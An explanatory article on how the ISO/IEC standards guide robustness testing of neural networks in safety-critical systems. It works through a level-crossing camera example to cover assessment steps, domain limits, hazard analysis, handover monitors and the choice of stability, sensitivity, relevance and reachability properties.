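# Testing neural networks for safety-critical systems: how standards guide the choice of properties, data and tests

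## What robustness means and the steps for assessing it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes or the machines that deliver radiation to cancer patients. Such systems now include neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. The networks mostly interpret camera images and other sensor readings. A network that works in the laboratory may fail in fog or when a lens gets dirty, so someone has to find out beforehand how much change it can withstand, which engineers call its robustness.

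The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish guidance on assessing robustness in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys the methods and sets out the order in which to do the work. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers mathematical proof. Part 3, still a draft under the same title as Part 2 (2025), covers statistics.

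### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A neural network is a large arrangement of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. For two inputs the formula is

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

If a neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.5, a constant of 0.1, and a function f that turns negative sums into zero, inputs of 1.0 and 0.6 give 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, while inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give −0.19, which becomes 0. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. As a whole, an image classifier is a function that takes pixel intensities, computes a probability for each possible label, and returns the most probable one.

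With conventional safety software, by contrast, an engineer writes a requirement (the motor must not start while the door is open), links it to the lines of code that implement it, and links those lines to tests. In Part 1, ISO/IEC cite ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, as one of the standards that require developers to justify embedded software in this way. An assessor can trace a requirement to its tests, or a test back to its requirement, and can check whether the tests have run every line.

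In a neural network, a requirement cannot be traced to particular lines of code. The program performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the task, so a single image runs nearly all of it, and full line coverage after one test means very little. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which no programmer wrote, and an assessor usually cannot identify a group of weights as the part that recognises a pedestrian.

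Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line and leave the rest alone, but retraining a network to remove one error changes weights that also affect its answers to other inputs, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. ISO/IEC regard such errors as built into deep networks and noted in 2021 that the known countermeasures worked only to a certain degree.

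Testing every input is also impossible. A colour image of n pixels, with 256 levels each for red, green and blue, can take 256³ⁿ different values. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 72,000 digits.

### Robustness and performance

ISO/IEC define robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Part 1 is mainly about changes in the input data, but the definition could also cover hardware failures and other problems. No system could maintain its performance under literally any circumstances, so much of the practical work is stating which circumstances count. Two terms help specify them. The domain is the set of inputs the designers intend the network to handle. A perturbation is a change to the input, natural or deliberate, that the network should withstand.

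As an example with invented figures, suppose a camera watches a railway level crossing, and a network classifies each image as "occupied" or "clear" before a train gets permission to proceed. The network's performance is measured under typical conditions, for instance as the share of occupied crossings it misses in clear weather. Its robustness to fog depends on how much that share changes in fog. If network A misses 2% in clear weather and 5% in fog, while network B misses 4% and 4.5%, then A performs better in clear weather, but B is more robust and also safer in fog. A claim of robustness still needs a performance figure beside it, because a network that missed 40% of occupied crossings in all weathers would show no drop in performance.

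Performance can also fall without any change to individual inputs. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe a speech recogniser whose designers expected equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of its users are male. If it recognises 95% of women's utterances correctly and 85% of men's, its overall score falls from 90% to 87%. ISO/IEC count this as a robustness concern. The same measurements can count as performance analysis instead if the developer's purpose in comparing the two groups is to understand the system and improve its design.

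Other parts of the system can provide some of the robustness. For example, the crossing could have a fog detector that passes the decision to a human signaller, and the assessor would then test how reliably the detector identifies fog.

### Verification, validation and the names of datasets

ISO/IEC standards define verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and validation as the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of a particular intended use. Suppose the specification for the crossing requires the network to detect people and vehicles in daylight, rain and fog. Engineers verify the network by testing it in those conditions. If the line runs through mountains but the specification omits snow, the network can pass verification and still be unfit for its intended use, which validation should reveal.

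Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" in a much narrower sense. They fit candidate models to training data, compare them on "validation data", and then measure the error of the chosen model on test data. A "validation accuracy" of 97% therefore helps a developer choose a model, but it does not show that the product has been validated.

The figure is also likely to be too high. Suppose a developer compares twenty candidates on 500 validation images, and each candidate's true accuracy is 95%. Chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the twenty, which the developer keeps, will score close to 97% on average. The final measurement therefore needs test data that played no part in the choice. An assessor who finds the word "validation" in a supplier's report should ask which meaning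 the supplier intends.

### The six steps

ISO/IEC divide the assessment into six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the testing, conduct it, analyse the outcome, interpret the results, and decide. If the network misses its goals, the assessors return to whichever earlier step needs correction.

A robustness goal identifies what to test and the metrics that will show success. Together these form the decision criteria, which the people responsible for the product can approve before testing begins. ISO/IEC give an example of a bad goal, that the network be robust to inputs dissimilar to its training data. The same network could fully meet or fully fail this goal, depending on which inputs the tester picked. Their better version restricts the inputs to the same domain, allows both physically possible and hypothetical ones, and refers to a list of metrics, but it sets no pass threshold.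 The draft of Part 3 requires the assessor to set one before the assessment. For the crossing, a usable goal would be that the miss rate in fog, with visibility down to 50 metres, is no more than 2 percentage points above its clear-weather value, shown with 95% confidence.

Planning covers the choice of methods, the test environment, the data to collect and the edge cases to include, and it produces a document called the testing protocol. For the protocol's detailed contents, ISO/IEC refer to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, the standard for trials of medical devices on people. Medical researchers write down their analysis before they see results so that they cannot later pick the one most favourable to the product. It is sensible to apply the same practice to neural networks, because a team with a network to sell faces the same temptation.

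| Part of the protocol | Entry for the level crossing |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Fog is common at the site in autumn, and a missed person may die |
| Objectives | Show that fog raises the miss rate by at most 2 points |
| Design and proposed analysis | 1,000 images of occupied crossings in clear weather and 1,000 in fog; the difference in miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Methodology | Statistical test on recorded images, none of them from a camera that supplied training data |
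| Monitoring | A second engineer checks labels and visibility readings as images arrive |
| Conduct | One run of a frozen version of the network |
| Record-keeping | Images, labels, software version and every output |

The protocol also holds the criteria for sourcing the data, including any legal limits on filming the public.

Testers can then run the tests in the real world, in simulation or in both. Suppose the network misses 20 of the 1,000 occupied crossings in clear weather and 50 of the 1,000 in fog. In the analysis, testers apply the metric from the goal and find that the miss rate rises by 3 percentage points, from 2% to 5%. The standard error of that difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.6 points.

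ISO/IEC cover interpretation in a single sentence, although this step requires much of the engineering judgement. The true rise might be under 2 points, since the interval includes such values. But the goal required evidence that it is, and the test has not provided it, so the assessors conclude that the network fails. Suppose they also look through the 50 missed images and find that 41 show a person more than 20 metres from the camera. This gives them a good idea of why the network fails.

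The corrections that ISO/IEC list for the return loop are to add goals, modify or add metrics, measure other aspects, or re-plan the tests. All of these change the assessment rather than the network. They are appropriate when the plan was poor, but a team that misses its target could also loosen the metric and pass without improving the network. An assessor would therefore do well to ask for every version of the protocol and the reason for each change.

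In the example, the fault lies in the network, so the developers retrain it on more images of distant figures in fog. They then need new test images, because they have already studied the failures on the old ones. On 4,000 new images for each condition, the network misses 80 in clear weather and 112 in fog. The miss rate is 0.8 percentage points higher in fog, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.5, and the network meets this goal.

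### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The fog test used a statistical method. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets to check whether a property reaches a target threshold. Another team with the same data should get the same result. According to ISO/IEC, these are the most common methods for assessing robustness.

Formal methods use mathematical proof to check whether a property holds everywhere in a stated domain, including for inputs that nobody has tried. At the crossing, an engineer might take one image that the network correctly labels "occupied" and ask whether any brightness change of up to 5% could change the label to "clear". ISO/IEC explain in Part 2 that the analysis ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. They also distinguish demonstrating that a system keeps its performance, which statistics can do, from proving it, which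 takes some form of formal analysis.

Empirical methods use experiment, observation and expert judgement to assess whether behaviour is satisfactory in the scenario at hand. The railway could install the camera at one crossing for a winter, leave every decision with the signaller, and have experienced staff review the network's output. Such a trial includes subjective opinion, so a second trial may not reproduce its results. Statistical methods also depend on observation, so this subjectivity is the only basis for treating the two separately.

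ISO/IEC state that no single family of methods measures robustness as a whole. Each yields partial indicators, and assessors usually combine them. Statistical testing can miss a rare failure that falls between its samples, and a proof about brightness does not cover fog. A trial that lasts a winter may never include a person on the tracks.

### The status of the three parts, and when they bind

Part 1 is a technical report that gives background and contains no requirements, so a supplier cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it. Part 2 has been an International Standard since August 2023.

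Part 3 is a draft International Standard. Such a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national member bodies that vote, and a final draft normally needs the same. ISO/IEC closed the ballot on Part 3 on 28 April 2026. ISO still listed it at that stage in June, and the final drafts that ISO (2026) sent out for voting in July did not include it. It therefore still counts as a draft, and its wording and clause numbers can change.

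In these texts, "shall" marks a requirement that permits no deviation, and "should" marks a recommendation (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). In Part 2, for instance, clearly defined attributes *shall* determine the domain, while training data *should* be representative of the data expected in use. A supplier that uses unrepresentative training data therefore departs from a recommendation but does not break a requirement of that clause.

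Even "shall" in an ISO or IEC standard binds only organisations that have agreed to follow the standard or must do so under a law, a regulator's rules or a contract. Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices have their own standards and authorities, and European law adds duties for some AI systems. In the level crossing example, the railway could make Part 2 binding on its supplier by writing it into the purchase contract.

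## Describing the intended use and how strict the assessment must be

The goal for the level crossing limits how far fog may raise the miss rate. It suits the site because autumns there are foggy and a train may set off after the network outputs "clear". If a council used the same network to count cars for a traffic survey, a missed pedestrian would harm nobody and the goal would make little sense.

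An assessment therefore starts from a written scope. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC require an organisation to document the intended domain and its attributes. The organisation must also state whether it is assessing unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. If the test method requires it, the organisation must also state how the output should behave under a perturbation. "Detects people on level crossings" is too short to specify any of this. A usable description would give the type of crossing, the camera and its mounting, the hours of operation, the person or equipment that receives the output, and what the train does after each output.

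Vague descriptions of the intended use are common, because engineers often choose machine learning for surroundings too complex to describe fully. ISO/IEC discuss this problem in TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is an identical national edition. ISO/IEC warn that a vague specification makes even the tolerable level of risk uncertain, because the specification determines what the safety function is. They propose an extremely detailed specification, data that cover the whole environment, or both. Data alone seem a poor substitute for a detailed specification, because an assessor cannot tell from a folder of images whether snow is missing by accident or because the line never gets any.

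### Setting the limits of the domain

In Part 2, ISO/IEC describe a domain through attributes, which are properties that a person or instrument can distinguish by number or category. One of their examples is a system that captures faces. A face should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and more than 70% of it should typically be visible. The system works best with the camera at face height and performs worse when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. It can also detect half-profile faces if most features are visible, but less accurately.

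Some of these limits are ready for testing. A face 50 pixels wide with only 60% showing above a scarf lies outside the domain, so a failure on it does not count against the network's robustness within the domain. Other limits need more work, because "less accurately" has no figure attached and the angles mark where performance begins to fall, which may not be where the domain ends. The supplier should state in advance whether a view from 35 degrees is inside the domain with a lower target or outside it altogether, so that it cannot settle the question in its own favour after a failure.

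A limit in pixels also has to suit the site. Suppose a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide, its lens covers 60 degrees, and a face is 16 centimetres across. At a distance of d metres, the image spans 2d × tan 30°, or about 1.15d metres, so the face is about 266/d pixels wide. Its width drops below the 40-pixel limit at about 6.7 metres, or at about 3.8 metres with a 90-degree lens. An installer who fits a wider lens to see more of the room can therefore move half the faces out of the domain without changing the network.

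Attributes can also be non-numerical, such as the words in a sentence or the links in a graph. ISO/IEC recommends setting bounds on these too. For example, the number of possible texts is unlimited, but a developer can set a maximum sentence length. The mix of inputs matters as well as their range, as with the speech recogniser that had more male users than its designers expected. The draft of Part 3 therefore lists nominal ranges, expected distributions, missing values and noise among the things a developer can describe.

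The meaning of a test result depends on whether the tested conditions are inside the intended domain. For a speech recogniser intended for German as spoken in Germany, ISO/IEC count background voices, a cheap microphone and words borrowed from English as unusual conditions inside the domain. Austrian German is out-of-distribution (OOD), a term for data from outside the intended domain or from differently distributed conditions. A developer may still test the recogniser on Austrian German so that users know what to expect in Vienna. Austrian German would remain outside the intended use even if the result were good, and a poor result would be a reason for a warning in the manual.

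### Finding the perturbations

Engineers can look for perturbations top-down, starting from the domain, or bottom-up, starting from experience. In the top-down approach, they divide the domain into parts and ask what can vary in each. ISO/IEC give the example of an autonomous vehicle, whose surroundings divide into weather, lighting and road conditions. At the crossing, weather would include fog, rain, snow and wind, and lighting would include low sun, headlights and darkness. The camera can also get dirty, vibrate or age, and the people on the track may be children, wheelchair users or someone who has fallen.

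The draft of Part 3 recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when there is usually no system in the field to learn from. For each perturbation, the developer should describe its type, how much it varies and how intense it gets, and justify the description. For example, the developer could replace "fog" with "fog with visibility down to 50 metres" and cite local weather records as the justification. This approach can miss perturbations that nobody on the team thinks of, such as spiders building webs across warm camera housings.

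In bottom-up work, engineers collect field data on failures, look for causes missing from the list, and revise the domain or the risks to match. ISO/IEC associate this with design and development, when recordings and prototypes begin to show what the inputs are really like. Each new risk then needs its own threshold and a justification for it.

Field data have the opposite weakness, since they contain only events that have happened and that someone noticed. Suppose a web covers the lens at a given crossing once every two years on average, at random. A three-month trial at one site then has an 88% chance of recording no web (e^−0.125). Running the trial at twenty sites would reduce that chance to about 8%. Even a recorded web may go unnoticed, because if the network outputs "clear" and nobody is hit, the log may show nothing unusual.

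The two approaches work best when engineers alternate between them. If field staff report that headlights reflected off a wet road hide a pedestrian, engineers can add that case to the list and then go back to the top-down breakdown to look for similar ones, such as low sun on wet rails.

### Tracing a wrong output to harm

Safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis to decide which perturbations need the most testing. They trace how a malfunction could lead to an accident, then estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be.

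A fatal accident can start when the network labels an occupied crossing "clear". The signalling system releases a train, and the driver cannot stop in time. Suppose 100 trains a day request permission, the crossing is occupied at 1 request in 500, and the network misses 2% of those cases. The system would then wrongly release 100 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.004 trains a day, or about 1.5 a year. The opposite error, labelling a clear crossing "occupied", only delays a train. But if it happens at 5% of requests, five trains a day stop unnecessarily, and staff may get into the habit of overriding the system.

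Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rated the hazards of networks that interpret camera images in automated cars by severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by whether a driver could still prevent the accident. A failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions can cause a fatal collision. Detecting an obstacle that is not there can trigger a wrong manoeuvre, which a driver may be able to correct. They assumed that no driver could step in when someone has deliberately altered the scene to deceive the network, since highly automated cars do not rely on a driver.

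The analysis produces safety goals that engineers cannot yet test. For unfamiliar conditions, Pavlitska and colleagues ask for reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". This is as vague as the goal of robustness to dissimilar inputs, and an engineer still has to specify the conditions, a metric and a threshold.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 links the test data to the results of the hazard analysis. Every safety-relevant scenario from the analysis should have corresponding data that cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause the risk. The data should also be numerous and diverse enough, and the network's answers should stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. For the crossing, a missed person in fog is one scenario, and its variations include children, cyclists and people lying down. A test set of 1,000 images showing only adults standing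 upright would nominally meet the requirement for a scenario but would leave out these variations.

### Advising, acting alone and handing over

The estimate of 1.5 wrong releases a year assumes that the network acts alone and nothing else stops the train. In that case, most of the testing effort should go into the network's own miss rate.

If the network advises a signaller who looks at the same picture, the number of wrong releases also depends on how many of the network's misses the signaller catches. Catching nine in ten reduces wrong releases to about 0.15 a year. After months of correct advice, the same signaller might catch only half, which leaves about 0.7. Testers therefore need to show signallers the images that the network gets wrong, including foggy ones that people also find difficult. ISO/IEC warn in TR 5469 that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce a risk enough and can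 add new ones. They describe a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

A network that hands over control needs a monitor that recognises when to do so. Suppose testers show 1,000 foggy images of occupied crossings to the network and a fog detector. The network misses the people in 50 images, and the detector fails to flag 50. If the failures are independent, both should fail on only two or three images. But the detector may miss thin fog in the distance, where the network also misses people, and then both might fail on 30. Each scores 95% in either case, so testers have to count the joint failures directly.

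Monitors can check the inputs for images unlike the training data or check the outputs for implausible results. Checking inputs will not catch a mistake on an ordinary-looking image, and the network's own confidence is unreliable, since classifiers often make mistakes with high confidence. The handover must also happen in time. A train that has not yet left can wait, but a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take over, so recognising fog only once the car is in it may be too late.

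### Grading AI by its role and its technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469 generalises these differences in an example grading scheme. One half of the scheme divides the role of the AI into usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to the crossing.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | The network releases the train |
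| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | The network reports a dirty lens to the signaller |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A learning program tunes a radar detector that later releases trains |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | A learning program tunes the signaller's display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The network switches on warning lights early, so fewer people are on the track when a train is due |
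| D | Isolated from the safety function | The network counts cars on a separate computer |

The other half concerns the technology. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but additional requirements and tests can cover what they lack. For Class III, no known methods can do this. One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while ISO/IEC expect deep-learning models to fall more often into Class II or III.

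Existing standards suffice for Class I technology at every usage level. They also suffice for any class at level D, because isolation keeps the AI away from the safety function. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs a set of requirements suited to the level. In 2024, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set for Class III at those levels. It also limits levels A1 to C to systems that finish learning during development.

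A neural network belongs in Class II or Class III depending on whether the available methods give enough assurance for the risk involved, so a developer cannot simply look up its class. A robustness assessment is part of the evidence. A team that puts its network in Class II at the start of a project is predicting that the tests will be good enough, and an assessor should ask which methods the team plans to use.

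The scheme also leaves out how bad an accident would be. A network that opens a factory gate and one that releases express trains could both be at level A1. Industries account for severity with integrity levels, which require stricter development and testing the more harm a failure could cause. Examples are the assurance levels in aviation and the automotive safety integrity levels in the car industry.

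TR 5469 is guidance. Its successor, the three-part TS 22440 series, is meant to add requirements in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to BSI, the British standards body, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. DIN, the German standards institute, lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025 and is intended for use with the existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 in April 2026.

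### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a network can be robust in one setting and not in another. They ask what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

Some measure of performance has to stay stable, and which measure to use depends on which errors do harm. A video filter for children should show almost nothing unsuitable, even if it also blocks many harmless films. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alerts. If the filter's makers tested only whether overall accuracy stays stable on blurry video, they could miss an increase in the number of unsuitable videos that get through.

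In their account, the use case, the data and the model determine which changes matter. The use case covers the field, the task and the surroundings. For example, a neural network used in a hospital may have to handle a different scanner, patient size or radiation dose. The type of data affects the form a perturbation takes, such as blur in an image or a typing error in a text. The model matters because design choices alter its weaknesses. For instance, batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network during training, often improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to misleading inputs.

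Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of networks that look for disease in medical images. One tested a network for detecting kidney cancer on tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a network to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the attack or the change of data, but they examined quite different risks.

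The comparison is good evidence that similar networks receive very different tests, but weaker evidence that they should be tested differently, because it reflects what two research groups chose to study. A laboratory can buy a new slide scanner and someone can tamper with an X-ray, but only a hazard analysis for the particular hospital would show which danger deserves more attention. Tamponi and colleagues would like field-specific standards, in addition to the general ones, to guide such choices.

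The table below sets out scopes for three uses, with invented limits.

| Part of the scope | Chest X-rays: advises a doctor | Level crossing: acts alone | Motorway driving: hands over to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Adults, frontal images, three named scanner models | One fixed camera, day and night, visibility of at least 50 metres, snow included | Motorways only, up to 110 km/h, visibility of at least 200 metres |
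| What must stay stable | Share of tuberculosis cases flagged | Share of occupied crossings detected | Share of obstacles detected in time to brake |
| Changes to withstand | Patients from another region, other lung diseases, different exposure settings | Fog, rain, low sun, dirt or webs on the lens | Spray, glare, objects placed to deceive the network |
| Harm to prevent | A patient goes untreated | A train hits someone on the track | The car hits an obstacle before the driver can react |
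| What to test with the network | Doctors reading images with and without its advice | The signalling equipment that acts on its answer | The monitor, and drivers taking over at speed |

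## Choosing the properties to test

The scope for the level crossing lists fog, low sun and dirt on the lens, and it names the share of occupied crossings that the network must keep detecting. Engineers cannot test a list. They first turn each entry into a robustness property, which is a checkable statement of how the output must behave under stated perturbations. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the general form, in which f is the network and X is a set of inputs:

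for every x in X, a stated condition holds for f(x).

A single x in X that breaks the condition is a counterexample. In Part 2, ISO/IEC describe four kinds of property (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and expect that others may emerge.

### Stability

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For a classifier, the property reads

label(x′) = label(x) for every permitted variation x′ of the input x.

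The neuron from the earlier example (0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1, with negative sums set to zero) is small enough to check by hand. If an output above 0.5 means "occupied", then x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.6 get that label, because the output is 0.6.

An engineer can then ask a closed question, such as whether the label stays the same if each input changes by up to 0.05. In the worst case x₁ falls and x₂ rises, and the output drops by 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065 to 0.535, which leaves the label unchanged. An open question asks for the largest change that leaves the label the same. The label changes once the output has fallen by 0.1, and the output falls by up to 1.3 for each unit of change in the inputs, so the answer is just under 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077. A closed question suits an acceptance test because it ends in a pass or a fail. An open question shows the margin and helps a developer compare two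 designs, provided that both networks do the same task on the same domain and the property has the same objective.

ISO/IEC recommend stability for any decision a network makes, such as classification or identification. The written criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property.

Stability is worth testing only where small changes to the input leave the right answer the same, so ISO/IEC advise against using it on chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. If a difference doubles every second, it is about a thousand times larger after ten seconds, so a network that predicts the position of a double pendulum ten seconds ahead should give very different outputs for nearly identical starts. A correct network would score badly on a stability test. ISO/IEC still allow engineers to compare networks by stability on such systems, but the more stable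 network is not necessarily the better one. The same problem arises on a small scale at the crossing, where the right label changes as soon as a pedestrian's foot crosses the edge of the danger zone.

Readers of aviation documents also need to watch the vocabulary, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "robustness" only for adverse inputs and "stability" for ordinary ones, while ISO/IEC use "robustness" for both. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's research report for EASA, compares the two usages.

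### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It suits regression, in which a network outputs a number such as a distance or a temperature. Exact equality would be too strict there, so the property sets a limit δ on the variation:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted variation x′ of x.

If the neuron's output were an estimate in metres, then by the earlier calculation, changing each input by up to 0.05 would move the estimate by at most 0.065 metres.

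An estimate can vary little and still be wrong. Where engineers know the true function g, they can limit the error directly by requiring |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ. In a talk published by MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace divides a bounded input space into regions and checks that the error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. This works for networks that imitate a known function of a few inputs, but not for a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian from a photograph, because no comparable formula gives the true distance from the pixels.

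For statistical tests, ISO/IEC extend sensitivity to include changes in a classifier's confidence. In their example, a program classifies a text as positive or negative. If a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of the text, the program's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

In the published Part 2, a note on sensitivity contradicts the definition directly above it. According to the note, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This appears to reverse the 2022 draft, in which ISO/IEC described sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative". Following the definition and writing out the formula is safer, and it also avoids confusion with the medical meaning of "sensitivity", the share of positive cases detected, which ISO (2021) includes among the performance metrics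 in Part 1.

### Relevance

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a pylon with a triangular shape like the cone's. The detector might still have passed many stability tests on pictures of that helicopter.

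Relevance is how much each part of the input influences the output compared with the other parts. If rᵢ(x) is the influence of pixel i on the output for image x, a relevance property for the crossing could be

the 100 pixels with the highest rᵢ(x) all lie on the person or vehicle.

ISO/IEC suggest checking relevance, for example whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels or predicts an engine failure from an overheating alarm. They recommend these checks for tasks that a person could also do, because a person can then judge the network's reasons.

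That judgement is hard to remove, partly because influence can be measured in different ways. One way is to multiply each input of the neuron above by its weight. For inputs of 1.0 and 0.6, the products are 0.8 and −0.3, so x₁ matters more. For inputs of 0.2 and 0.9, they are 0.16 and −0.45, so x₂ matters more. Another common measure is how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the second pair of inputs, the sum is −0.19 and the output is zero, so a slight change to either input has no effect and both inputs matter equally by this measure.

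Even with an agreed measure, experts can disagree about which order is acceptable. One network may find pedestrians by their legs and another by their heads, and both may be acceptable. ISO/IEC therefore want the protocol to specify how the experts will settle disagreements, for instance by a vote. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC add that each analysis is valid for only one input, and that generalising from a few analyses amplifies the bias of whoever interpreted them.

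Formal methods can replace part of this judgement. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines robustness for a chosen set of input features. An engineer could try to prove that a given image keeps the label "occupied" when only its background pixels change, up to a set limit. A person still has to decide which pixels are background and whether the background should affect the label.

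### Reachability

The properties above apply to each input separately. When a network steers something, its output affects the next input, and small errors can add up. Suppose a network sets the heading of a hospital delivery robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, and each heading is off by 1 degree. If the errors alternate between left and right, they roughly cancel out. If they are all to the left, the robot drifts 2.6 centimetres sideways each second and is almost 80 centimetres off course after half a minute. A test on separate camera images would give the same score in both cases.

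Reachability is whether a system steered by the network can get into a given set of states. The property needs a model g of how the surroundings respond, a set of starting states and a set of failure states:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(sₜ)), and sₜ is never a failure state, for every permitted start s₀ and every step t up to T.

For the robot, a state would include its position and direction, and a failure state would be any state in which it touches a wall. Engineers can also ask whether the robot always reaches a goal, or use a formal method to find the starting states from which it is safe. If the outcome depends partly on chance, for instance because the floor is sometimes wet, the property limits the probability of failure instead. ISO/IEC give the example of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

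Test data for reachability must consist of coherent sequences, and a robot that chooses among five headings every second has 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences in half a minute. The draft of Part 3 therefore recommends statistical methods only when the range of outputs is small enough and testers run enough sequences. The MLEAP Consortium goes further, rating formal methods as suitable and statistical methods as unsuitable, arguing that reachability requires strong guarantees. Numalis, one of the consortium's three members, sells a formal verification tool and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so the two sources' agreement on the value of formal methods is not independent. Sampling seems reasonable for a claim such as "fewer than one collision in 10,000 trips" but inadequate for "no collision is possible".

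A reachability result also depends on the model g. If the model assumes a dry floor, a proof holds for dry floors.

### Local and global properties

A local property specifies how a network must behave on inputs close to one sample input. ISO/IEC give the example of a network that correctly classifies an image as a car and must still do so after any rotation of the image by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this property applies only to that image and those rotations of it.

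A global property covers every input in the domain. For example, if each of the neuron's inputs changes by at most ε, its output changes by at most 1.3ε, whatever the starting inputs. A small change can still alter the neuron's label, however. Inputs of 0.8875 and 0.6 give an output of 0.51, just enough for "occupied", but changing each input by 0.05 can lower the output to 0.445, which is too low for that label. Any classifier that assigns more than one label across a continuous domain has such borderline inputs, so it cannot meet a global requirement that no small change ever alters the label.

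Researchers avoid this problem by exempting uncertain outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier definition under which no small change to an input may alter a label that the network gives with high confidence. The researchers found this too strict for some networks that seemed sound, so they proposed that two similar inputs need the same label only if the network is confident about both. At the crossing, the weaker definition would allow a small change to turn a high-confidence "occupied" into a low-confidence "clear". This is acceptable if low-confidence outputs go to the signaller, but it is dangerous if the train gets permission anyway.

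Global properties are also harder to prove, because the verifier has to compare all pairs of similar inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness could handle networks with about 15 neurons, while theirs handled up to 500. Image classifiers are usually far larger. "Every input" is also hard to define for images, since most arrangements of pixels look like static and have no correct label. Global properties are easier to write when each input variable, such as speed or altitude, has a meaning and a known range.

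For larger networks, developers often check local robustness around many sample inputs and use the share that pass as an estimate of overall robustness. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this helps compare networks but guarantees nothing about unchecked inputs. If 980 of 1,000 images pass, the assessor has 980 local proofs and a statistical estimate for the rest of the domain.

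### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

The form of a property also depends on whether its inputs lie inside the intended domain. For the recogniser of German as spoken in Germany, an engineer can model background noise by mixing other voices into a recording, up to a stated volume, and require that the transcript not change. ISO/IEC consider direct tests of this kind especially useful for in-domain robustness, which they say includes resistance to adversarial examples.

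Austrian German is out of distribution for this speech recogniser. A tester cannot simply edit a Berliner's sentence into what a Viennese speaker would have said, because both vocabulary and pronunciation differ. The tester instead compares the error rates on recordings from Germany and Austria, and the property to test becomes a limit on how much higher the Austrian rate may be.

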